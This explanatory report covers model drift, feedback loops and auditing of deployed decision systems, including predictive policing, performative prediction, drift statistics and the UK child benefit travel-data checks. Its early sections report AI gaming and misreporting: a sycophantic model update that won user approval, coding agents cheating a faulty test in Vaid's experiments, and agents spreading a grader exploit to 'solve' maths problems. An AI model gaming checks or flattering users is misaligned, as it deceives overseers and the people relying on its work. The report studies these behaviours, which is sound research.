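The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. The results of its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, were good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. But that trial partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in the trial, whether or not its answers were good for people.

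Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against favourable test results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the model's sycophancy was clear, and the company changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when user trials look good.

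### New surroundings for an unchanged model

The procedures around a model can drift even when the model stays the same. In 2020, Michigan paused its sepsis alerts but left the scores as they were, and HMRC changed its child benefit checks between the pilot and the national rollout. An AI agent's surroundings include what other agents have written, because agents read it before they act.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads in this way. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one faulty test rejected every correct solution. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit code that failed it. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to get past the faulty test.

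When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

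Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected". Agents may learn from the label what the system permits, but they can still learn from the code how to pass a test that honest work cannot pass.

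Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents, though the influence between neighbours may have run both ways. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

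Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks. A run at Google DeepMind suggests the same thing can start without a planted cheat. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents were working on 71 open mathematical problems and had correctly solved 37 in about an hour when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34, which would have looked like success to anyone watching only the number of solved problems.

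### Police patrols and the urn model

So far, the drift has mostly come from outside the model. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) distinguish external changes, such as an ageing population, from changes that a model's own predictions cause. Predictive policing is the standard example of the second kind. The software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then produce new crime records.

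*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models these loops with an urn of coloured balls. In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B.

1. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B.
2. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.
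4. The next day starts with the new mix of balls.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of days in either area, but the old records contain 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer spends about 600 days in A and finds 60 crimes, and spends about 400 in B and finds 40. The records now contain 120 crimes in A and 80 in B. The new records seem to confirm that A has more crime, but the officer found more crimes there only because of the extra days of patrol.

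The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, the share usually settles between 50% and 70%, and more data of the same kind will not correct a share that has settled away from 60%.

If the areas differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% in B. If b is the share of patrols that go to B, then B's share of new records is

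0.11b / [0.11b + 0.10(1 − b)]

With evenly split patrols, B supplies 52.4% of the new records, which matches its share of the crime. But the system uses those records to send more patrols to B. When B gets 60% of the patrols, it supplies 62% of the records, and at 90% it supplies 91%. B's share of the records is always a little higher than its share of the patrols, so in the long run all the patrols go to B.

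This drift can be very slow, however. Starting with 50 balls of each colour, B's share on the expected path takes roughly 7,000 recorded crimes to rise from 50% to 60%. Real software tends to discard old records, which speeds up the drift. In simulations where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each round, Ensign and colleagues found that over 1,000 days the system moved towards sending every patrol to one area.

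The simulations used data from Oakland, California. The area with the most drug-crime records had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. But estimates based on public health data put daily drug use at 3.69 incidents in the first area and 2.36 in the second. If patrols were allocated in proportion to estimated drug use, 61% would have gone to the first area, compared with 99% at the start if they were allocated by the records alone.

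Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. Between the two Oakland areas with the most records, the correct share for the first was 56.7%. If the software gives equal weight to reports and police discoveries, and both reflect the true crime rates, the formula puts the long-run share at about 60%. That is much closer to the correct share than 100% is, but the assumption that reports reflect true crime rates is generous, because people report crimes more readily in some areas than in others.

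Ensign and colleagues propose that the software ignore some of what patrols find, and a larger share in areas that officers visit more often. Suppose A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and B gets 100, and the rates are still 10% in A and 11% in B.

| | Patrols | Crimes found | Share kept | Crimes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 900 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| Area B | 100 | 11 | 90% | 9.9 |

The crimes kept are in the correct ratio, 10 to 11, but the software ignores about four-fifths of the discoveries, which makes its estimates noisier. The method also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in A, the software will still overestimate crime there.

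Pagan and colleagues describe another feedback loop whose effects can be hard to see. If a voice assistant works badly for people with foreign accents, some of them stop using it. The developer then collects fewer recordings of such voices, and the next version may work even worse for them. Meanwhile, average accuracy among the remaining users could rise.

### When retraining settles down

The usual answer to drift is to retrain the model on recent data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked what happens if the model is the cause of the change. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes after an institution deploys that model. The expected error of a deployed model, its performative risk, is

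PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where Z is a case with its outcome and ℓ measures the error. Retraining means fitting the next model to the data that the current one produced:

θ_next = the θ′ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is stable if this step returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower PR. The stable model and the optimal model can differ, as an example adapted from the paper shows.

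A bank has equal numbers of borrowers with patchy records (X = 1) and good records (X = −1). It predicts that a borrower will default with probability ½ + θX, and charges people with higher predictions more interest. The extra cost makes them more likely to default, so the true probability is

P(Y = 1 | X) = ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX

Before the bank had a model, 70% of borrowers with patchy records defaulted, so the bank starts with θ = 0.2. After it raises their interest rates, 74% default. Repeated retraining gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and soon about 0.25, where the predicted and actual default rates agree. The table gives the average squared error for three models.

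| Model | Predicted default, patchy records | Actual default, patchy records | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, θ = 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model, θ = 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though its predictions are too high, because it leads the bank to charge borrowers with patchy records even more, which pushes more of them into default and makes their outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" refers to the bank's prediction error, and the model can be bad for borrowers, like the self-fulfilling predictions in the second section. The stable model is perfectly calibrated, but it has also raised the default rate of borrowers with patchy records, from 70% to 75%.

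Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if three conditions hold. The error function must be smooth, so that a small change in the model or data changes its slope by a limited amount, with a constant β for that limit. It must also be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ. Finally, the world must not react too strongly to the model:

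W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖, with ε < γ/β

W₁ measures how far one distribution is from another, so ε is the largest shift in the data per unit of change in the model. If any condition fails, retraining may never settle. If they all hold and the error does not change too sharply with the data, the stable and optimal models are also close together.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a navigation app whose predictions change the traffic. When the app predicts that a road will be clear, it recommends that road, and so many drivers take it that it jams. If the app then retrains on the jam, it predicts another, so drivers stay away and the road is clear. With each retraining the prediction switches again, so the predictions alternate forever and are always wrong.

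The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but people are often still affected by earlier models. If last year's interest rate worsened a borrower's credit record, the record does not recover as soon as the bank changes its model.

### Statistics for detecting drift

Many institutions learn the true outcome of a case only months later, if ever, so they often start by monitoring the scores. The population stability index (PSI) compares the scores at launch with recent ones. An analyst sorts the scores into bands and computes

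PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i)

where e_i is the share of cases in band i at launch and a_i is the share now. Analysts commonly treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change, and anything higher as a large one. The next table uses invented figures for the benefits agency, which flags the claims in the top band.

| Score band | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution to the PSI |
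|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Lower middle | 30% | 30% | 0.000 |
| Upper middle | 13.3% | 18% | 0.014 |
| Flagged | 6.7% | 12% | 0.031 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.067 |

The number of flags per 100,000 claims has risen from 6,700 to 12,000, a change that is unimportant by the usual rule. But at 100 reviews a day, the last flagged claimant would wait 120 working days instead of 67. The sepsis figures give a similar result. With only two bands, patients with and without an alert, the rise from 9% to 21% produces a PSI of about 0.10. More bands would give an equal or higher PSI, but a PSI threshold doesn't account for how many alerts the nurses can handle.

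The PSI also cannot detect a change in P(Y | X) that does not affect the scores. If a new law makes half of the low-scoring claimants ineligible, their scores stay the same until someone changes the model or its inputs.

A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, is better at finding small changes that last. It adds up how far a measure has risen above its normal level:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − b − k)

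Here x_t is this week's value, b is the normal level and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. In the sepsis data, about 9% of patients set off an alert in a normal week. With k set to half a percentage point and h set to 2, the chart would have looked like this.

| Week | Patients with an alert | Above 9.5% by | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
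| First COVID-19 case | 9.4% | −0.1 | 0 |
| One week later | 10.6% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Two weeks later | 15.2% | 5.7 | 6.8 (alarm) |
| Three weeks later | 20.5% | 11.0 | 17.8 |

The University of Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, so a CUSUM chart might have given staff an earlier warning. However, these alert figures are averages over 24 hospitals, and a doubling of alerts would be obvious without a chart. The chart's advantage is clearer if the rate rises from 9% to 10% and stays there. No single week would look unusual, but the running sum would grow by half a percentage point a week and pass the limit in the fifth week. A lower limit would raise the alarm sooner but would also cause more false alarms.

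### When success looks like decay

As the heart attack example in the second section showed, a model's measured performance can get worse because acting on its predictions helps patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows how large this effect can be and how to correct for it.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 300 of the flagged patients and 100 of the others would deteriorate. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent deterioration in 150 of the 300 patients, whose alerts then count as false alarms.

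| | Without the doctors' response | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 300 | 150 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 60% |

The model is as good as before, and 150 patients are better off. In one set of simulations by Ansari and colleagues, observed precision was off by about 65% when alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points.

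They correct the figures by estimating what would have happened without the alerts. For precision, the formula is

true precision = observed precision − CE / P(A)

where P(A) is the share of patients with an alert and CE is the model's effect on the overall rate of deterioration. In the example, alerts prevented 150 cases among 10,000 patients, so CE is −0.015. The formula gives 0.15 + 0.015/0.10 = 0.30, the original precision.

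CE is hard to find because the hospital has to know how well the treatment works, and doctors choose whom to treat for reasons that the records may not contain. Ansari and colleagues also assume that the model affects care only through its alerts. Withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients would avoid most of these problems, but could deny them help that has become standard care.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the 2026 test of Epic's model, a patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help make itself count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

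### What else to monitor

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes six areas for monitoring from a report by NIST, the US standards agency. Besides the model's performance, they include operations, how people use the system, and the system's wider effects. Four simple signals would cover much of this for an agency that stops payments.

| Signal | What a change may mean |
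|---|---|
| Flag rate, the share of cases with a flag | The cases, the threshold or the model have changed |
| Override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject | Reviewers see more mistakes or trust the system less. A fall may mean that they have stopped checking |
| Appeal success, the share of appeals that claimants win | Decisions are getting worse, or only people with strong cases now appeal |
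| Time to restore a payment after a mistaken stop | The backlog is growing, even if the flags are as accurate as before |

All four signals are available long before the agency knows the true outcome of every case, but averages can hide long waits. If nine families in ten get their payments back after one week and the tenth waits 20 weeks, the average is less than three weeks. The agency should also record the longest waits and count the people who never appeal. A change in any signal is a reason to examine a sample of cases, since it could have several causes.

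Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after deployment. Providers are roughly the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name, and high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The provider must have a written monitoring plan, collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, it must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The effort should be in proportion to the risks, and the article prescribes no particular statistic or alarm level.

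The rules for these uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. In practice, the monitoring duty will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

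Providers will depend on their customers for much of the information. A software company can log scores and flags, but the benefits agency knows how many appeals succeeded and how long families waited for their money. The Act requires institutions that use high-risk systems to monitor them and to inform the provider of risks. However, police forces do not have to give providers sensitive operational data, which could include the patrol records needed to detect the feedback loop in the urn model.

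## How the UK's child benefit checks went wrong

In August 2025 HMRC, the UK's tax authority, began suspending child benefit for parents who might have moved abroad, according to travel records. About 60% of them turned out to be entitled to the money. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, follows the checks from pilot to redesign and covers classification, routing, incentives and drift.

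HMRC did not use machine learning for these checks. The Home Office, which is responsible for the border, compared a list of claimants with airline data and sent back a list of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC staff then suspended the payments by hand. The case shows how much the harm from an unreliable match depends on the procedure around it. It can't show that an accurate model does harm, because there was no model and the matches were often wrong.

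HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Entitlement generally ends after eight weeks living abroad, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. Parents are supposed to report a move, but HMRC may hear nothing from them between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so a mistaken payment can continue for years. HMRC estimated that it overpaid £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on the benefit. It had originally estimated that it lost £10 million to £30 million a year to people who had left the country.

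### The pilot

HMRC ran the pilot from March to December 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, and HMRC removed 79 of them for reasons such as the claimant's death or a government posting abroad.

Experienced compliance staff then looked for the remaining claimants in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax. They found evidence that 527 people, or 12% of the matches, were still working in the UK, and HMRC did not pursue them. The check took some judgement, because a payroll record can also come from an occupational pension or an international employer. It could not help self-employed parents, whom PAYE does not cover.

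HMRC needed a second source because the travel data had known gaps. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so a family that cancelled a holiday at the last minute could appear to have left. The pilot also used only flight data, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry or train could appear never to have returned. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data was enough to start an enquiry but not to establish where someone lived.

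HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 claimants, suspended their payments at once and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 2,245 of them (61%) ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks, and took this as support for suspending payments first.

But the pilot had also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families. HMRC's equality assessment described the effect on such families as a "small additional administrational burden", which leaves out the income they lost while gathering the evidence.

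### What changed before the rollout

The National Audit Office identifies three main changes between the pilot and the first rollout.

| | Pilot | First rollout | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before any contact | At the end of the enquiry, after the suspension | Routing |
| Travel records searched | Previous 12 months | Previous five years | Classification, changed by drift |
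| Form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area | 14 questions | 73 questions on 14 pages | Routing |

HMRC had planned to use tax credits staff, who had compliance experience. When they were not available in time, it hired temporary staff, decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs more vaguely that the aim was to streamline the process (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). A payslip that would have kept a parent out of the pilot now helped only after the money had stopped. The flag was also weaker evidence, because it no longer excluded people with an obvious job in the UK.

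Nobody at HMRC decided to extend the travel window to five years. The share of claimants with a match was about the same as in the pilot, so staff did not discover the change until after the rollout had begun. The longer window made it more likely that HMRC would question a parent about a stay abroad that had ended before the child was born.

HMRC had a better reason for using the longer form. Some people who move to Europe keep their entitlement under the UK's Withdrawal Agreement with the EU, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. But HMRC sent the form to everyone flagged over travel to the European Economic Area, whatever their nationality. It gave claimants a month to reply and asked for evidence including travel tickets, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a medical summary. HMRC had not tested the form or consulted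 its own staff who specialise in writing to the public.

Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed the new form and the later payroll check at a workshop in May 2025. These changes are an example of drift in procedure. No senior official was responsible for the whole programme, and HMRC's internal auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks. A cross-government board had recommended a wider rollout based on the pilot, but its remit was data sharing, and HMRC did not have to tell it about changes to the enquiries.

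The evidence on incentives is less direct. Nobody earned a fee for suspending a payment, but HMRC expected to find 20,475 ineligible claims in the first year and save £128 million. It judged the programme by figures such as the number of ineligible claims and the losses prevented, and had no direct target or measure for claimants' experience. The National Audit Office concludes that HMRC's focus on fraud led it to give too little thought to the people affected. The shortage of experienced staff is still the better-documented reason for moving the payroll check.

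### From a few hundred enquiries to 23,794

HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week until the middle of September, then 1,438 in the week of 15 September and 5,240 in the week of 20 October. By the end of October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

Claimants had a month to respond, so HMRC sent thousands of new letters before it knew the results of the previous ones. Phone calls gave an earlier signal. HMRC handled four calls for every 100 active enquiries in the week of 15 September, and 13 two weeks later. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise.

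The government minister Dan Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*, told Parliament that HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October. Yet HMRC made more suspensions in the week of 20 October than in any other week, more than a fifth of the total. By then journalists were also reporting on the checks. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes how its joint work with the Guardian uncovered cases where HMRC had relied on airline bookings that nobody had used.

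The match was least reliable in Northern Ireland, where people often fly home to Dublin and cross the land border. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there and eventually confirmed that 744 of the claimants were eligible. The flag's precision there was therefore about 10%, compared with about 40% in the rest of the UK.

Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested to the Treasury Committee that the pilot had missed this because it probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. That many cases should have been enough to reveal the problem. At a precision of 10%, HMRC would have found about 14 ineligible claimants, compared with about 75 at the pilot's overall rate of 54%. A breakdown by nation would have made that gap obvious, unless the payroll check had already removed most of the mistaken matches.

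At the end of October HMRC stopped opening enquiries and began running a simpler payroll check on the cases it already had. By mid-November it had used this check to restore 5,327 payments automatically. It also let people confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents, and gave them four more weeks to reply. It apologised and offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress.

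### How many suspensions were mistaken

HMRC's own percentages for the two stages are hard to compare because, in the pilot, the payroll check removed people before they were counted. The National Audit Office therefore calculated both sets of results as shares of all the matches HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed. The figures are from April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
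|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 34% | 37% |
| Removed by a payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Still open | 0% | 3% |

On this basis, moving the payroll check can't by itself explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because the people it cleared are counted in both columns. The move affected whether those people lost their money before they were cleared.

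HMRC attributes the fall to the phone calls. The National Audit Office agrees that accepting claimants' word probably made the checks easier to pass, and HMRC adds that its simpler payroll check favoured claimants. If HMRC is right, some of the people it cleared were living abroad, and the true share of ineligible claimants was higher than 38%. The longer travel window may also have contributed to the fall by bringing in people who had returned years earlier. HMRC would have to compare the results for recent and older absences to find out.

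Other mistakes could have made the 38% too high. HMRC ends the benefit if a claimant never replies. Marks told the Treasury Committee in January that about 5,600 people had not responded to any letter or call, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Many probably had, but the published totals combine them with people for whom HMRC had good evidence of a move abroad. In the pilot, about 14% of ineligibility decisions were later overturned on appeal, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

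HMRC also gave Parliament the wrong figures for several months. Marks (2026) sent corrected ones in a letter of 2 September.

| Date | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible share of closed cases, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 19% |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 8% |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 8% |
| End of February 2026 | | 13,700 | 41% |
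| 27 July 2026 | | 14,400 | 39% |

The first reports wrongly included cases that HMRC had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of an earlier letter. The widely quoted figure that HMRC had wrongly suspended 71% of the claims came from the uncorrected December total.

Even the corrected figures were misleading while many cases remained open. Eligible parents had good reason to reply quickly, so HMRC closed their cases first. In December only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, but the figure rose to 41% by February as HMRC decided the remaining cases. In January Marks had correctly predicted a final figure between 30% and 50%.

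The National Audit Office said in a press statement that HMRC suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants. That number appears to include only the 8,829 people HMRC had confirmed as eligible after an enquiry. The 5,327 people cleared by the later payroll check had also lost their payments, so the total was 14,156 in April and about 14,400 by July.

### Savings, complaints and missing figures

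HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. The estimate covers about 9,500 ineligible claims, an average of £6,300 each. That is more than four years of benefit for one child at the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week, so the estimate presumably depends on how long HMRC thinks people would have kept claiming.

HMRC had projected from the pilot that the checks would save £366 million over five years. With some smaller checks included, it expected to save £389 million at a cost of £28 million, a return of about 14 to 1. The government normally looks for at least 3 to 1, which the programme would easily exceed even if the savings were half as large. But the calculation dates from before the rollout, so it excludes the cost of repairing the mistakes, and it counts only money spent by the government.

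HMRC also points out that complaints stayed low and that by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people, or about one in 280 of the eligible claimants whose payments it stopped. This is weak evidence that the others suffered no loss, because the complaint figures cover all child benefit checks and parents who wanted compensation had to show loss or distress to the same office that had asked for their bank statements. Between August and February, HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout.

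HMRC could tell the auditors how many claims it had found ineligible and how much it thought it had saved, but not how many people had received the 14-page form, though it believed most had. It also could not say how long it took on average to restore a payment. It explained that cases opened and closed on a rolling basis and that it had no data on how long each one took.

A rough average does not require the length of each case, because

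average wait = average closing date − average opening date

Based on the weekly figures, cases opened on about 5 October on average. Based on the monthly totals, eligible claimants' cases appear to have closed in late November on average, if most of the November closures came in the first half of the month. These claimants therefore waited about seven weeks on average, assuming that their cases opened at the same time as the others and that payments resumed when the cases closed. HMRC paid the arrears, but a family with one child would have been about £190 short by then, and some families waited much longer.

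Suspending payments first saved little in comparison. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost HMRC about £1.1 million if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two. That is at most 3% of the £60 million, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. Meanwhile, HMRC withheld about £2.7 million from eligible families, even if each had only one child.

### The second rollout

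HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. Claimants now have at least a month to provide evidence before HMRC suspends a payment, and another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC again checks payroll records before contacting claimants. The Home Office data include travel by ferry and Channel Tunnel train. HMRC excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence.

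The first form has 15 questions. HMRC sends the longer form only to people whose answers suggest they may be covered by the Withdrawal Agreement. It no longer asks for letters from schools or doctors, and parents have been able to send evidence online since April.

The month's notice is probably the most important of these changes. Running HMRC's simpler payroll check first in 2025 would have spared about 5,300 of the 14,400 eligible families. A month's notice could have spared every family that proved its case in time, even with the same unreliable travel data. Better matching still helps, because it saves people from having to prove anything.

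At first HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team reviewed how staff had handled each case. HMRC doubled the weekly number in the second half of April and later moved the checks into normal operation. Marks reported in September that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650, and that the claimant was ineligible in almost half of the closed cases.

Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout and presents it as a sign that the checks still find many ineligible claims. But the 39% includes people whom the payroll check later cleared, while the new process removes such people before counting. Without them, the figure for the first rollout would be about 51%. The new results therefore do not yet show that the other changes have made the matches more precise. With five in six cases still open, the share could also change a lot, as it did the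 previous winter.

HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million forecast in the government's 2024 budget. To limit the shortfall, it is discussing with the Home Office whether to extend the period of travel it searches, as happened by accident in 2025. This time it plans to exclude people whose absence came before their child benefit award, and to avoid investigating anyone twice for the same risk.

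## Auditing every stage of a decision system

The National Audit Office traced the failure of the child benefit checks by following claims from the travel records to the restored payments, but by then HMRC had stopped payments to about 14,400 eligible families. An institution can examine its own system in the same way before launch or during use. A system-level audit covers the whole path from an incoming case to its consequence, including forms, queues and deadlines as well as scores.

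### The steps of an audit

An auditor could examine the benefits agency from the running example in six steps.

1. Draw the stages and note who controls each one. The agency's stages might be the application, the data match, the score, the flag, the suspension, the review and the appeal. A supplier may control the score and a manager the threshold, while the law fixes the deadline for appeals. If nobody can name the person in charge of a stage, that is already a finding.
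2. List what the agency records at each stage and what it does not. HMRC, for example, could not tell the auditors how many parents had received its 14-page form.
3. Calculate the share of cases that pass each stage, overall and for each group of claimants.
4. Examine the thresholds, default actions, overrides and appeals. The auditor needs to know who chose the threshold and what costs they had in mind, what happens to claimants who don't reply, which recommendations caseworkers reject, and how many people appeal and win.
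5. Interview the staff, because people often depart from the written procedure. A caseworker can explain what she does with an incomplete file and how many files her manager expects her to finish in a day. Claimants may be the only people who know that a letter was confusing.
6. Trace a sample of cases from end to end, and compare each result with independent evidence such as payslips.

The sample can be fairly small. If a fault affects 5% of cases, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the formula used earlier for misrouted messages. The auditor still has to recognise the fault. The auditor should also add cases that a random sample could easily miss, such as the longest waits and the people who never replied. The sample also needs some claims that the system did not flag, because otherwise the auditor will learn nothing about the ineligible claims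 the system missed.

Auditors can examine a system only if they know it exists. In August 2026 a state review criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026).

### How small gaps add up

For the third step, auditors often use a selection ratio, which is one group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 is the customary warning sign. Galdón-Clavell (2026) explains in *Applied and Filtered* that this threshold comes from 1978 US federal hiring guidelines and is a benchmark, not a legal finding of discrimination.

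Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for work, and three different offices handle the search, the shortlist and the interview.

| Stage | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio | Left in A | Left in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50% | 45% | 0.9 | 500 | 450 |
| Shortlist | 40% | 36% | 0.9 | 200 | 162 |
| Interview | 50% | 45% | 0.9 | 100 | 73 |

Each office could truthfully report a ratio well above 0.8. But the ratio for the whole process is the product of the three:

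0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

Over seven stages, even a ratio of 0.95 at each would bring the total down to about 0.70.

Looking only at the final result can also mislead. If women pass one stage at 0.8 times the rate of men and the next at 1.25 times the rate, their overall pass rate equals men's. The women whom the first stage wrongly rejected don't benefit from the higher rate at the second, because they never reach it.

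The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If the benefits agency mistakenly flags 2% of valid claims from one group and 6% from another, the shares not flagged are 98% and 94%, a ratio of 0.96. But valid claims from the second group are flagged three times as often. When a stage can hurt people, the auditor should also compare the rates of harm.

### Barcelona's employment agency

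Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, uses an outside company's recruitment platform, TalentClue, to find candidates for employers. Galdón-Clavell's audit covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The auditing firm, Eticas, which also examined the Latin American child-alert system, divided the agency's work into seven stages.

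| Stage | Who decides | What the agency did not know or record |
|---|---|---|
| Employer submits a vacancy | Employer | Whether the requirements were discriminatory |
| Agency assigns an analyst | Agency | How analysts' decisions compare |
| Analyst chooses search terms | Analyst | The terms |
| Platform searches for candidates | TalentClue and analyst | How the platform matches people, and which filters the analyst used |
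| Platform returns profiles | TalentClue | Which people the search left out |
| Analyst draws up a shortlist | Analyst | The reasons for each choice |
| Employer interviews and hires | Employer | What happened to candidates, at least systematically |

The platform let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency had no record of how often they did so.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the others were men, women were hired at about 0.93 times the rate of men. The shortlists were less equal than the final hires.

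| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. Women's concentration in lower-paid sectors does not explain the whole gap, because it appeared within 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12.

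Age mattered too. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of the women and 13.3% of the men. People aged 55 and over were effectively absent from the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may never have registered, searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

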